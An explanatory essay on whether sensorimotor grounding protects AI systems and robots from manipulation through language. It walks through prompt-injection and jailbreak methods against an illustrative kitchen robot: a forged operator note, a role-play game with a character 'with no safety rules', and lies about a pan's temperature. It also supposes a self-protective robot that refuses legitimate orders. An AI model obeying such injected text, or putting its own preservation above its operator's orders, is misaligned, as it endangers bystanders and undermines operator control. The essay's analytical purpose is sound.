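# Does sensorimotor grounding make AI systems harder to manipulate through language?

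## What do grounding and manipulation through language mean?

Sensorimotor grounding is the connection between a system's words or internal representations and its perception and action. A cook, for example, connects the word "hot" with a feeling in the fingers and a habit of reaching for a cloth. A chatbot trained only on text learned the same word from how it is used with other words.

Manipulation through language is the use of words to make a system act against its operator's intent or its safety rules. An attacker can speak the words, type them, or write them where the system's camera will capture them.

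Research on grounding and research on manipulation through language became connected when engineers began to put language models in charge of robots, because a sentence that misleads the model can now make a robot move in the wrong way as well as produce bad text. Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers argue that a machine with grounded words would be harder to misdirect. That claim is hard to judge partly because "grounded" has several meanings, and a machine can be grounded in one sense but not in another.

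### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked where a computer's symbols get their meaning. The AI systems of the time stored knowledge as symbols and rearranged them using explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. A program could apply a hundred correct rules to the token PAN, but only the people using the program connected that token to actual pans.

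Harnad's example is someone who has to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every unknown word leads to a definition made of more unknown words, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round. The task is very hard but possible for a learner who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have managed something similar with ancient languages by using their first language and their knowledge of the world. A learner with no first language could not even start, and Harnad thought that a purely symbolic computer was in that position. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) concludes that some word meanings must come from a source other than definitions, and that once enough of them do, the regress stops.

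For Harnad, that source was the senses. An *iconic* representation is an analog copy of what an object projects onto the sense organs, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. A system can compare these copies to judge whether two horses look alike. A *categorical* representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things they might be confused with, so the system can name what it sees. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and descriptions can build on them. For example, someone who can already recognize pans and shallow things can learn what "skillet" means from a sentence.

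Plugging a camera into a symbol processor does not by itself ground its symbols. Harnad complained that people who treated the senses as peripheral devices had skipped the hard part, picking out the things the symbols stand for. The philosopher John Searle was more pessimistic. In his Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Critics proposed adding cameras and microphones to the room. Searle answered, as *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts, that these supply "just more Chinese", since the new signals are further symbols for the person to shuffle. Searle and Harnad were concerned with meaning rather than security, but the same doubt applies to any robot built by attaching a camera to a finished language model.

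### Five kinds of grounding

Today's language models are not symbol systems in Harnad's sense. A large language model (LLM) cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers, a vector. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the old worry survives this change, because vectors defined by other vectors go round in circles just as symbols did. They also point out that researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

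- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and so does a map of Paris.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to representations of perception and movement. "Football" has it if the word is bound up with the movement of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball.
- **Relational grounding** connects words to other words, as when a child learns that bachelors are unmarried men.
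- **Communicative grounding** is the work that two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other, for example by asking for a garbled sentence again.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects words to a store of facts. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, took a patient's symptoms and searched its stored rules for a likely blood infection.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding connects a system's representations to the world. In their view, the other four kinds, including sensorimotor grounding, connect representations only to one another. Their thought experiment is a brain implant called the sensorigraph, which records everything its wearer perceives and does. Millions of people wear one from birth, and engineers train a model on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require, but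 it would have learned from records of people's contact with the world, much as an LLM learns from their writing.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, reference requires a causal link and a history. An internal state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carries that information. The history makes error possible, because a state whose function is to detect edges can fail to detect them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a text-only model can meet both conditions. People who live in the world wrote its training text, and developers then train it further to give accurate answers, which favours internal states that track facts about the world.

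Others do not go that far. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that an LLM has no grounding of its own and exploits the grounding that people put into its training text. Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a middle position: a model may have a derivative form of reference inherited from human practice. This dispute is about whether a model's word "pan" refers to pans. Manipulation depends more on whether anything besides words can influence what the system does with the word "pan". Text-only models have a measurable deficit here. According to *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), the models' representations of concepts resemble people's on features unrelated to the senses but fall well short on sensory and motor ones.

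The term "sensorimotor grounding" is still ambiguous. According to Rhee's summary of the later version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, it covers both a link between words and sensory or motor representations inside a system, and direct contact between the system's sensors and the world. A robot's sensors can be in contact with the world even if its words aren't linked to any such representations.

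### From language model to robot

A text-only model takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images but still produces text, which can be a plan. In one common method, engineers train the VLM on pictures with captions until a picture of a pan and the word "pan" have nearby vectors.

A VLM can therefore serve as a robot's *planner*, the part that chooses the steps. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot, "Take the pan to the sink." Speech recognition turns the microphone signal into text, and an image encoder turns the camera picture into vectors. The planner combines them and issues a step such as "grasp the handle". The *controller* turns that step into motor commands. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. A text-only model can also do the planning if other software first describes the scene in words.

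A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes from images and an instruction to movements directly. Engineers start from a trained VLM and train it further on robot data, often recordings of people steering robots through tasks by remote control. Google's RT-2 was the first to carry the name. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the general form as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t].$$

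$I_t$ is the set of camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ is the instruction in words, and $q_t$ is the robot's measurements of its own posture, such as joint angles. The policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to possible actions, and $A_t$ is a short sequence of future movements. Producing several movements at once helps a model that runs a few times per second control an arm that needs commands tens of times per second.

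Many VLAs are a single network. Others keep a planner and a controller apart, and Kadam and Parsa accordingly split the policy into a product of two:

$$\pi_{\text{planner}}(z_t \mid \ell_t, I_{0:t}) \times \pi_{\text{controller}}(A_t \mid z_t, q_t, I_t).$$

The planner takes the instruction and all the images so far, $I_{0:t}$, and passes an intermediate output $z_t$ to the controller. Often $z_t$ is a short phrase, but it can also be a path drawn across the image. The user's words go only to the planner, and the body's state goes only to the controller. The planner therefore processes an attacker's instruction without access to the body's state, and the controller receives only the resulting step, which looks like any other.

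The boundary between the designs is unclear. *VLAMotor* (2026) classifies the model π0.5 as a planner with a separate controller, while Kadam and Parsa count it as one network that produces a subtask in text and then movements.

| Machine | Input and output | Sensorimotor grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only LLM | Text to text | None of its own; its training text holds traces of other people's perception |
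| VLM | Images and text to text | Ties words to images, not to movement |
| LLM or VLM planner with a separate controller | Text, usually with images, to steps; steps to motor commands | The robot has contact with the world, but the planner's words gained no tie to movement from it |
| VLA | Images, instruction and posture to movements | Training ties words to both sight and movement, as far as the robot data reach |

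Referential grounding does not follow the same order. In a 2026 post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a language model added to a robot to translate commands gains no new ability to refer just because another subsystem moves around. They find VLAs a more interesting case because training preserves internal states that help the robot choose successful actions. A robot that asks "which pan?" is doing communicative grounding, whatever model it uses.

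Even a VLA's grounding is limited. According to Kadam and Parsa, most of these models receive only the current camera images, an instruction and, for work with the hands, the robot's current posture. A kitchen robot with only these inputs cannot feel that a pan is hot. It can at best infer the heat from steam or a lit burner, and once it turns away from the stove, it may keep no record that the burner was on.

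### Why commands and data arrive together

Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the network by whistling. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that a new standard fixed this from the 1980s by sending commands on a separate channel that callers could not reach. Similarly, a programmer can mark what a visitor types into a database as data, so that the database engine never runs it as a command.

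A language model has no separate channel for commands. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a user's commands and an untrusted document both appear as ordinary language in one *context window*, the text the model works from. The model predicts the next token from all of it. For this reason, David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers may never fully fix this weakness as they did with databases.

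Developers label text to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or an outside source such as a web page, and they train the model to rank these sources. OpenAI calls its ranking the Chain of Command and assigns every instruction a level of authority. But such a ranking is a goal of training that the architecture does not guarantee (*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 2026). In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside several models to see how they represent the source of a passage. They found that style had more influence than the label, so the models represented text that sounded like the user as the user's even when it was labeled otherwise.

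According to *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026), the core of a typical vision-language-action (VLA) model processes image tokens and text tokens as one joined sequence. A note on the kitchen wall, seen through the camera, therefore reaches the same network as a spoken command. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the vision system reads such text correctly but the model wrongly treats it as an order. Better vision would not have prevented that error.

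### The attacks and how researchers count them

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is usually the user. In *prompt injection*, an attacker gives a system an instruction that conflicts with the task its operator gave it. The injection is *direct* if the attacker puts the instruction in a message to the system, and *indirect* if the attacker hides it in material that the system reads or perceives, and the system follows it as if it came from the operator. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application. For a robot, the material can be a sign, a label or a screen in the room.

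Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the text impersonates a source with more authority than its real one. A user who puts a forbidden request inside a story impersonates nobody, so their definition excludes that jailbreak.

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker intended:

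$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{trials in which the attack succeeded}}{\text{all trials}}$$

An attack on a robot can count as successful when the planner agrees in words, when it writes a dangerous plan, or when the arm carries the plan out, and the same set of trials can give a different success rate for each. Liu and colleagues therefore insist that evaluators follow an attack through to the final state of the room. The success rate also depends on the attacker. The taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a rate achieved with full access to a model's internals is weak evidence of what a passer-by could do.

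### Belief, authority and willingness

The kitchen robot from earlier is now carrying a hot pan past several people. Its rules forbid it to hand anyone a hot object, and it takes orders from its operator. Someone in the room wants it to hand over the pan.

This person can tell the robot that the pan is cold. If the robot accepts this, it hands the pan over without breaking any of its rules, which allow it to pass people cold pans. The attack has changed the robot's **belief** about the pan. A belief here is whatever state makes the robot treat something as true, and the term doesn't imply that the robot has an inner life.

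An attacker could also leave a note on the counter, posing as the operator and ordering the robot to give the pan to whoever stands nearest. The robot may still register that the pan is hot. The attack changes **authority**, meaning whose instructions the robot accepts, by getting it to treat the note as an instruction from its operator.

The attacker could instead propose a game in which the robot plays a character with no safety rules, then ask the character for the pan. The robot has the pan's temperature right and correctly identifies the speaker as a guest. The attacker is using the role-play to try to change the robot's **willingness**, meaning what it agrees to do.

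The attacks defined above do not each correspond to a single target. Indirect prompt injection mainly attacks authority and role-play jailbreaks mainly attack willingness, but an injected note could also attack belief by saying that the pan is cold. Although authority is arguably a kind of belief too, about who wrote the note, that belief calls for different evidence. A thermometer can settle whether the pan is cold, but examining the pan will not reveal who wrote the note. A model may also obey the note without representing its author, because the text sounds like a command.

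OpenAI classifies manipulation differently. It traces requests for forbidden content, attempts to extract private information and prompt injection to one root cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. This is a reasonable guide to training, and OpenAI reports that training models to rank instructions by trust improved several safety properties together. The classification is less useful for judging what sensors and a body contribute, because it groups the guest's game with the forged note and has no obvious place for the guest who only lies about the pan.

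If the robot hands over the hot pan, an experimenter cannot tell from the outcome alone which of the three failed. To find out, the experimenter would have to ask the robot for the pan's temperature, repeat the trial with a guest speaking the note's words, and make the same request without the game.

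## Why might a grounded system be harder to manipulate?

The kitchen robot might resist the guest who wants the hot pan because it understands the guest's words better than a text-only model would, because it can check the pan for itself, or because it has something of its own to lose. Researchers have written about each of these ideas, but mostly in relation to meaning, intelligence or safety in general. Drawing a conclusion about manipulation usually requires an extra step, which tends to be the weak part of the argument.

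### The argument from meaning

A defender of this argument reasons roughly as follows:

1. A text-only model learns from the forms of words alone, meaning the marks and the patterns they occur in.
2. Meaning connects those forms to something outside language, and a learner cannot work out the connection from the forms.
3. A system that lacks the connection cannot tell a sentence that makes sense from one that only sounds as if it does.
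4. Manipulators often use sentences that only sound as if they make sense.
5. A system with perceptual concepts will therefore reject some sentences that a text-only model accepts.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a well-known defence of the claim that form cannot teach meaning (NLU is natural language understanding). They describe meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

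where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers use expressions to get across or get done. A pair $(e, i)$ belongs to $M$ if a speaker can use $e$ to evoke $i$, and understanding $e$ means recovering $i$. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window that speaker and listener share. A model in training sees the expression but never the intent or the window.

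"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send the kind of praise that B used to send. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it cannot connect the word "stick" with a stick.

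Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment counts against the idea that grounding protects against manipulation. The octopus, which has no experience of the objects it writes about, deceives A, who has handled coconuts and sticks. Bender and Koller explain that the deception works because A is an active listener. She assumes that whoever writes English means something by it, and she supplies the sense that the replies lack. She also has a false belief about who is writing, and nothing she knows about coconuts could correct it.

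Later evidence also weakens the claim that text-only models cannot tell sense from nonsense. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They also describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers a screen uses to mix a colour. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for colour names outside those examples. Text evidently carries a good deal of the world's structure, enough for a model to recognise that butter should not be smoking in a cold pan. But the model cannot find out whether a particular pan is cold. If someone falsely says that it is, the sentence still makes sense, as most useful lies do.

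Research on perceptual concepts provides better support for the argument. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that human concepts are perceptual symbols. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) summarises the theory, people form representations while they perceive things and later reuse them to think about those things. On this view, understanding "the pan is cold" partly means re-creating what a cold pan looks and feels like. If a robot did something similar, the sentence would lead it to expect a cold pan, and steam rising from the pan could contradict that expectation.

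So the improved argument predicts that grounding gives some protection against false beliefs, wherever the system can perceive what the words describe. It also applies to what the system is willing to do, because role-play jailbreaks change the description of an act without changing the act. A robot that represents "hand her the pan" and "the pirate passes over his treasure" as the same arm movement, ending with the same burned hand, should be harder to confuse by renaming things. But it could still recognise that the movement will burn her and do it anyway.

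The argument predicts very little about authority. *Minds in movement* (Barrett and Stout, 2024) reviews a long-standing difficulty for theories like Barsalou's, which must explain how people build a concept such as "justice" out of sights and movements. The philosopher Guy Dove calls this the symbol *un*grounding problem. He and many others answer that people supplement perceptual simulation with language, a second system with its own properties. "Operator" and "permission" seem closer to "justice" than to "pan". If Dove is right, a grounded system would depend on words for the concepts it needs to reject a forged order.

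In Harnad's account, grounding requires more than perception. Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, holds that a learner grounds a word by trial and error with corrective feedback, until it can do "the right thing with the right kind of thing". Perhaps a thousand words learned this way are enough for the learner to get the rest from definitions. The source of a definition does not need to be grounded, so a grounded robot could learn new words from a chatbot.

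In Harnad's theory, even a fully grounded learner gets most of its vocabulary from what others say, and a liar can use the same channel. This limits the theory's use as a theory of security. Grounding does give the learner one advantage. If someone tells it that a skillet is a deep pot with a lid, it can compare that definition with the skillets people show it, but it can't check a definition of "authorised user" this way.

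Harnad has long objected to add-on senses, and in *“Body Awareness”?* he applies that objection to language models. He compares trying to ground a finished model, by connecting individual words to things in the world, to a jellyfish trailing its tentacles. He also calls grounding trivial in a robot with toy-sized abilities. His theory therefore predicts no protection for a robot made of a language model, a camera and an arm. This also makes the theory hard to test, because if an attack on a present-day robot succeeds, a defender can say the robot lacked real grounding.

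### Does a sensorimotor link reach the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière object to the whole approach because, as the previous section described, they think sensorimotor grounding only joins one kind of representation to another. The philosopher William Rapaport made a similar complaint about Harnad's theory in 1995. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Rapaport held that the supposed link between word and world really connects two internal representations, one of a perceived word and one of the perceived world. Grounding of this kind does not necessarily lead out of the circle of words, and "at best, it widens the circle."

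A defender might reply that sensory representations are special because they resemble what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that resemblance would then have to explain why they are special, and that it is too easy to find to explain this. Anyone who looks for a structural match between two sets of things can nearly always find one.

Harnad gives a better reply in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), which responds mainly to the abstract of the paper it criticises. He writes that that paper discusses something other than what he meant by grounding. His word "apple" is grounded because he can recognise and handle apples. That ability fails if the thing in his hand is a pear, whereas a link between two internal states does not depend on any actual fruit.

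Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree, since they accept that an agent can acquire reference by acting. Their example is an experiment by Hill and colleagues (2020) in a virtual room. As the agent explored, whenever it fixed its view on an unfamiliar object, a line of text named the object, such as "This is a dax". The experimenters then shuffled the objects and told the agent to pick up a dax, rewarding it if it chose correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's word "dax" refers to daxes, because training kept the internal states that led it to the correct object. Their 2026 post expresses interest in VLAs for the same reason.

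This seems to be the best reply a defender of the embodied view can give. A link that survives training because it makes actions succeed depends on the world as well as on other representations. But in the virtual room, success meant carrying out the instruction, so the agent learned to follow instructions in the same trials that taught it what a dax is. VLAs also learn from examples that pair an instruction with the movements that fulfil it. Grounding words this way gives a robot no practice in deciding whom to obey, and it may make the robot better at carrying out a stranger's orders.

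The dispute about reference also matters less for manipulation than it first appears. Suppose the kitchen robot has a temperature sensor and a circuit that keeps the gripper closed above 50 °C while a person is within reach. The circuit protects the guests because the sensor's reading depends on the pan's temperature and nothing a guest says can change that reading. This works even if no state of the circuit is *about* heat in any philosopher's sense.

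### The argument from contact with the world

That independence also supports a different argument, which needs no theory of meaning. A lie about the pan works only if the robot relies on the description, and a robot that can measure the pan doesn't have to. If it keeps measuring as it works, it has more chances to discover a mistake, possibly before the pan is handed over.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave this way of thinking its best-known form in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He argued that a robot should sense its surroundings often and act on what it senses, rather than build a detailed internal description and reason from that, as was standard in AI at the time. According to *A review of embodied intelligence systems*, early AI systems worked from static data and fixed rules, while research on embodied intelligence treats intelligence as the product of a closed loop in which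 an agent acts on its environment, perceives the result and acts again. Brooks was trying to make robots that could cope with real rooms, not robots that could resist deception, but a false description is a problem for a robot whether or not anyone intended it.

When a user tells a chatbot that a pan is cold, the chatbot has no pan to examine, and almost everything it knows about the user's situation comes from what the user wrote. *Shared worlds, shared minds* adds that generative models cannot direct their own learning or choose what to attend to, read or ignore. An agent that chooses where to look could collect evidence that nobody offered it.

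The prediction about belief is easy to test. Lies about things the robot can sense should fail or soon stop working, while lies about everything else should work as well as they do on a chatbot. There is a lot the robot can't sense, including what happened before it came in, what is inside a sealed container, whether a guest has an allergy, what the operator said on the phone, and, if it has only an ordinary camera, the temperature of the pan.

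Contact also helps only if the resulting evidence determines what the robot does. A typical robot's planner receives the guest's sentence and the camera image together, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will follow the image when the two conflict. A later section covers experiments on whether it does in practice. An attacker can also use true statements to steer the robot's attention. For example, "Feel the handle, it's cool" may be accurate, but it sends the robot to the wrong part of the pan.

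Perception can help a robot judge whether an instruction comes from someone with the authority to give it. A robot that watched a guest write the note on the counter has evidence about the note's origin that no chatbot gets about a web page. It might also recognise the operator's face or notice that a spoken command came from the wrong end of the room. This advantage is real but limited, because the robot still needs a rule for who has the right to direct it, and perception can't supply that rule. Attackers can also put text in the robot's surroundings, so a robot that consults its surroundings more often may come across more forged orders.

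The argument barely applies to willingness, because a guest who proposes a game has said nothing false about the pan. Yann LeCun's case for world models extends the argument from what an agent can see now to what it can predict, which could matter more for willingness. Brooks's approach offers another possible source of protection. If a robot stops whenever something touches its arm, and the part that stops it takes no input from language, then no sentence can prevent it from stopping. A robot made entirely of such parts would be immune to manipulation through language, but it also couldn't take instructions in language from its operator. Engineers put language models into robots so that people could direct them with words, and attackers use the same input.

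### The argument from bodily stakes

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's account because he holds that grounding is an achievement of organisms, which have concerns of their own. A thirsty animal cares whether the pool ahead is water, whereas a robot with excellent cameras may have no such interest in anything it sees.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers could give machines an interest of this kind by making them vulnerable. Their model is homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits it needs to survive. They suggested building robots from soft materials that can be damaged and having them regulate their own condition. Such a machine would have a reason to prefer some outcomes to others, because some would bring it closer to breaking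 down.

Damasio also co-wrote *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that preceded their 2026 paper in *Neuron*. Multimodal models take in images or other signals as well as text. Kadambi and colleagues distinguish *external embodiment*, interaction with the physical world, from *internal embodiment*, the persistent modelling of a system's own internal state. They say AI research has concentrated on the external kind. In one of their examples, a dinner guest asks, "Where is the salt?", and the listener draws on a sense of where their own body is, what a hand can do with a salt shaker and what the guest wants. They propose giving machines internal variables such as energy, thermal stress and arousal, which would change over time and affect what the system finds rewarding.

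As an argument about manipulation, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Living things have to keep certain internal conditions within narrow limits, so their actions can cost them something.
2. These costs restrain them and give them reasons to hesitate, check or refuse.
3. Current AI models have no such conditions to maintain, so nothing they do costs them anything.
4. They therefore have no reason of their own to resist someone who is trying to steer them.
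5. A model with a working equivalent of these costs would have such a reason.

The preprint supports the steps about living things and about what current models lack, but it does not include the step about steering. Kadambi and colleagues do claim that internal embodiment "may reduce the risk of misaligned or maladaptive behaviors", including indifference to others, and could increase cooperation. But they never discuss anyone trying to mislead or misdirect a model, and none of the tests they propose includes an attacker. One test would check whether a model rests or looks for "food" when its internal state requires it, even if its task suffers. Others would look for helping behaviour and self-monitoring.

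The remark about manipulation comes from Marco Iacoboni, a senior author of the paper, who says in a UCLA Health press release, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, that a system without internal costs has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently". A University of Southern California release, *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), quotes Kadambi on the absence of "built-in costs or disincentives" but does not mention manipulation. Iacoboni's remark is an expert's conjecture rather than a finding, and it deserves testing.

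The experiment that both releases describe shows a weakness in perception, and no one in it tried to manipulate the models through language. A point-light display shows a person as about a dozen dots placed on the joints. People recognise the figure at once, and even newborns can. When Kadambi and colleagues showed such an image to Google's Gemini 2.0, it described a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but it failed when the image was turned by 20 degrees, as did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These failures are not strong evidence that a model needs a body, since Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better architectures to fix them.

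One could derive a mechanism for resistance from the preprint's discussion of predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and works to reduce the errors. Kadambi and colleagues write that the brain has to predict signals from inside the body more precisely than signals from outside, because survival depends on keeping the internal signals within a narrow range. A machine built on this principle would hold firmly to certain internal values whatever anyone told it. For example, it would rely on its battery gauge even if a guest said the battery was full.

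This would protect the machine's beliefs about itself, but the guest's lie is about a pan. UCLA Health's list of internal signals includes uncertainty, processing load and confidence, which are quite unlike energy and thermal stress. A robot that tracked its own uncertainty might notice that it does not know how hot the pan is, and check before handing it over. This self-monitoring would help protect its beliefs about the pan, and the robot would not need to be vulnerable or have anything at stake.

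Grounding would make the kitchen robot less willing to harm a guest only if harm to the guest mattered to the robot. The robot's gripper can probably tolerate a hot pan, so handing it over would burn the guest without harming the robot. Kadambi and colleagues cite work on agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by reward. Those agents had needs of their own, but they behaved prosocially only when the experimenters had coupled the agents' internal states. By analogy, the kitchen robot would have to register a threat to the guest's hand as a threat to itself, and someone would have to build that in.

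Giving a machine a stake in its own condition can also make it less obedient to its operator and easier for an attacker to manipulate. A robot that protects itself may refuse a legitimate order to work near the stove, even though no one has manipulated it. Its concern for itself also gives an attacker something to threaten. For example, a guest could tell the robot that its motor will overheat unless it immediately puts the pan in someone's hands. If the robot cannot check this claim quickly, a robot with no concern for its motor would be safer. A later section describes experiments on bodily signals in machines.

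A system can also have a reason to refuse that isn't *intrinsic*. Developers train text-only models to decline dangerous requests, and the models often do so even though they have no body to protect. Iacoboni might answer that it is easier to argue a system out of a trained habit than out of avoiding real harm to itself. That could be true, but neither the preprint nor the releases compare the two under attack.

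### Understanding an order and knowing who may give it

None of the three arguments helps much with authority, for a general reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière come close to it in discussing SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model translated requests into steps for a robot. Given "bring me an apple", the model produced steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple". They note that goals like these have a different *direction of fit* from statements. A statement is false if it does not match the world, whereas a goal is satisfied when someone changes the world to match it.

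A robot can check the claim "The pan is cold" with a thermometer, but "Hand me the pan" expresses a goal, which no sensor reading can make false. The robot might have other grounds for refusing. The pan might be out of reach, which a body helps the robot find out, or handing it over might injure someone, which the robot could foresee if it understood heat and skin. The speaker might also have no right to ask, which depends on who owns the robot and what they have agreed with whom. If two people make the same request about the same pan and the robot should obey only one of them, its grasp of "hand", "me" and "pan" doesn't help it tell which, because the words mean the same to it in both cases.

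Manipulation usually also requires the target to understand the message. The forged note works only on a robot that can read, and the guest's game works only on one that can follow a story. As a robot understands more, an attacker can try more hints, pretexts and appeals to the spirit of a rule, but the robot also has more ways to see through them. Better understanding could therefore raise or lower the attack success rate.

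Knowledge of speakers is the kind of understanding most likely to help. Bender and Koller argue that a listener has to form hypotheses about the speaker's state of mind, and they warn against confusing what a speaker intends to convey with the truth, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. A robot that could reason about why a guest is so keen to tell it a pan's temperature would have a defence that does not depend on measuring the temperature. But this is a communication skill, which a system could be good at without a body. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, A has a body and still mistakes the octopus for B.

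## Does having a body protect people from manipulation?

People learn their first words while they look at things, handle them and hear adults correct them, so they have more sensorimotor grounding than any machine. If grounding made listeners hard to mislead, people should be hard to mislead. Psychologists have studied how much people use their senses and muscles to understand sentences, and how often other people's words lead them to deny what they see or to do something that visibly distresses them.

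### Do people understand language with their bodies?

On Barsalou's view, a listener partly re-creates what a sentence describes. *Grounding language in action* (Glenberg and Kaschak, 2002) reported the best-known behavioural evidence for this, the action-sentence compatibility effect. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body. "Art handed you the pen" describes movement towards the body, and "You handed Art the pen" describes movement away from it. If understanding the sentence involves rehearsing the movement, people should answer faster when the two directions match. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds on responses that took about 1.8 seconds.

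A later study of 1,278 participants in 18 laboratories failed to replicate the effect (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021, *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*). The researchers declared in advance that they would treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and among native English speakers the average effect was at most about half a percent of the response time, or roughly 10 milliseconds. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part, so hostility to the theory can't explain the result.

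A similar prediction is that someone who reads that a pencil is in a cup will recognise a picture of an upright pencil faster than a picture of one lying flat. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) tested nearly 4,000 people and found no compelling evidence of this advantage.

Brain imaging still favours the embodied view, though the evidence has another possible explanation. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) reports that reading "pick", "lick" or "kick" increases activity in the brain areas that control the hand, mouth or foot. Morey and colleagues say that their result has no clear implications for this evidence. But *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis and a new proposal for grounding conceptual content* (Mahon and Caramazza, 2008) had already suggested that a person might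 first understand "kick" through an abstract concept, with activity then spreading to the motor areas. Similarly, Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but nobody concludes that they recognised the bell by salivating. Mahon and Caramazza also cite patients who can no longer use certain tools but can still name them.

Researchers therefore disagree about whether this bodily re-creation, which they call simulation, is necessary for understanding, merely helpful, or a by-product. Körner and colleagues argue that it has some useful role but do not claim it is necessary. Research on people born blind suggests that it is not necessary. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim and others asked blind and sighted people how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups judged that two fire engines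 were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. Some blind participants also explained that polar bears are black in order to absorb heat, which was coherent reasoning about a colour they could not check by sight.

The blind participants had the concepts they needed to reason about colour but couldn't check the colour of a particular object. A text-only model is in a similar position when someone lies to it about a pan. The failed replications weaken the idea that a grounded listener catches false sentences by simulating them, but not the simpler idea that a listener who can see can check a claim by looking.

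### When a group contradicts the eyes

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment on how people respond when everyone around them says something they can see is false. In groups of seven to nine, male students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one student in each group worked for Asch, and on 12 of 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The wrong lines were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 real participants gave the group's wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

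The result has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent. They also cite an average of 25 percent across 44 close replications. The usual complaint, which Lönnqvist (2026) makes in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, is that textbooks present the study as proof of conformity although about two thirds of the critical answers were independent.

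Asch's interviews suggest that participants who gave wrong answers often hadn't changed their beliefs. Some decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along to avoid spoiling the results, or repeated the wrong answer even though they suspected that the rest were just following the first speaker. A few other participants came to believe the majority but kept reporting what they saw, because they thought that was their job. In the terms used for the kitchen robot, the group sometimes changed participants' beliefs and sometimes changed only their willingness to say what they saw.

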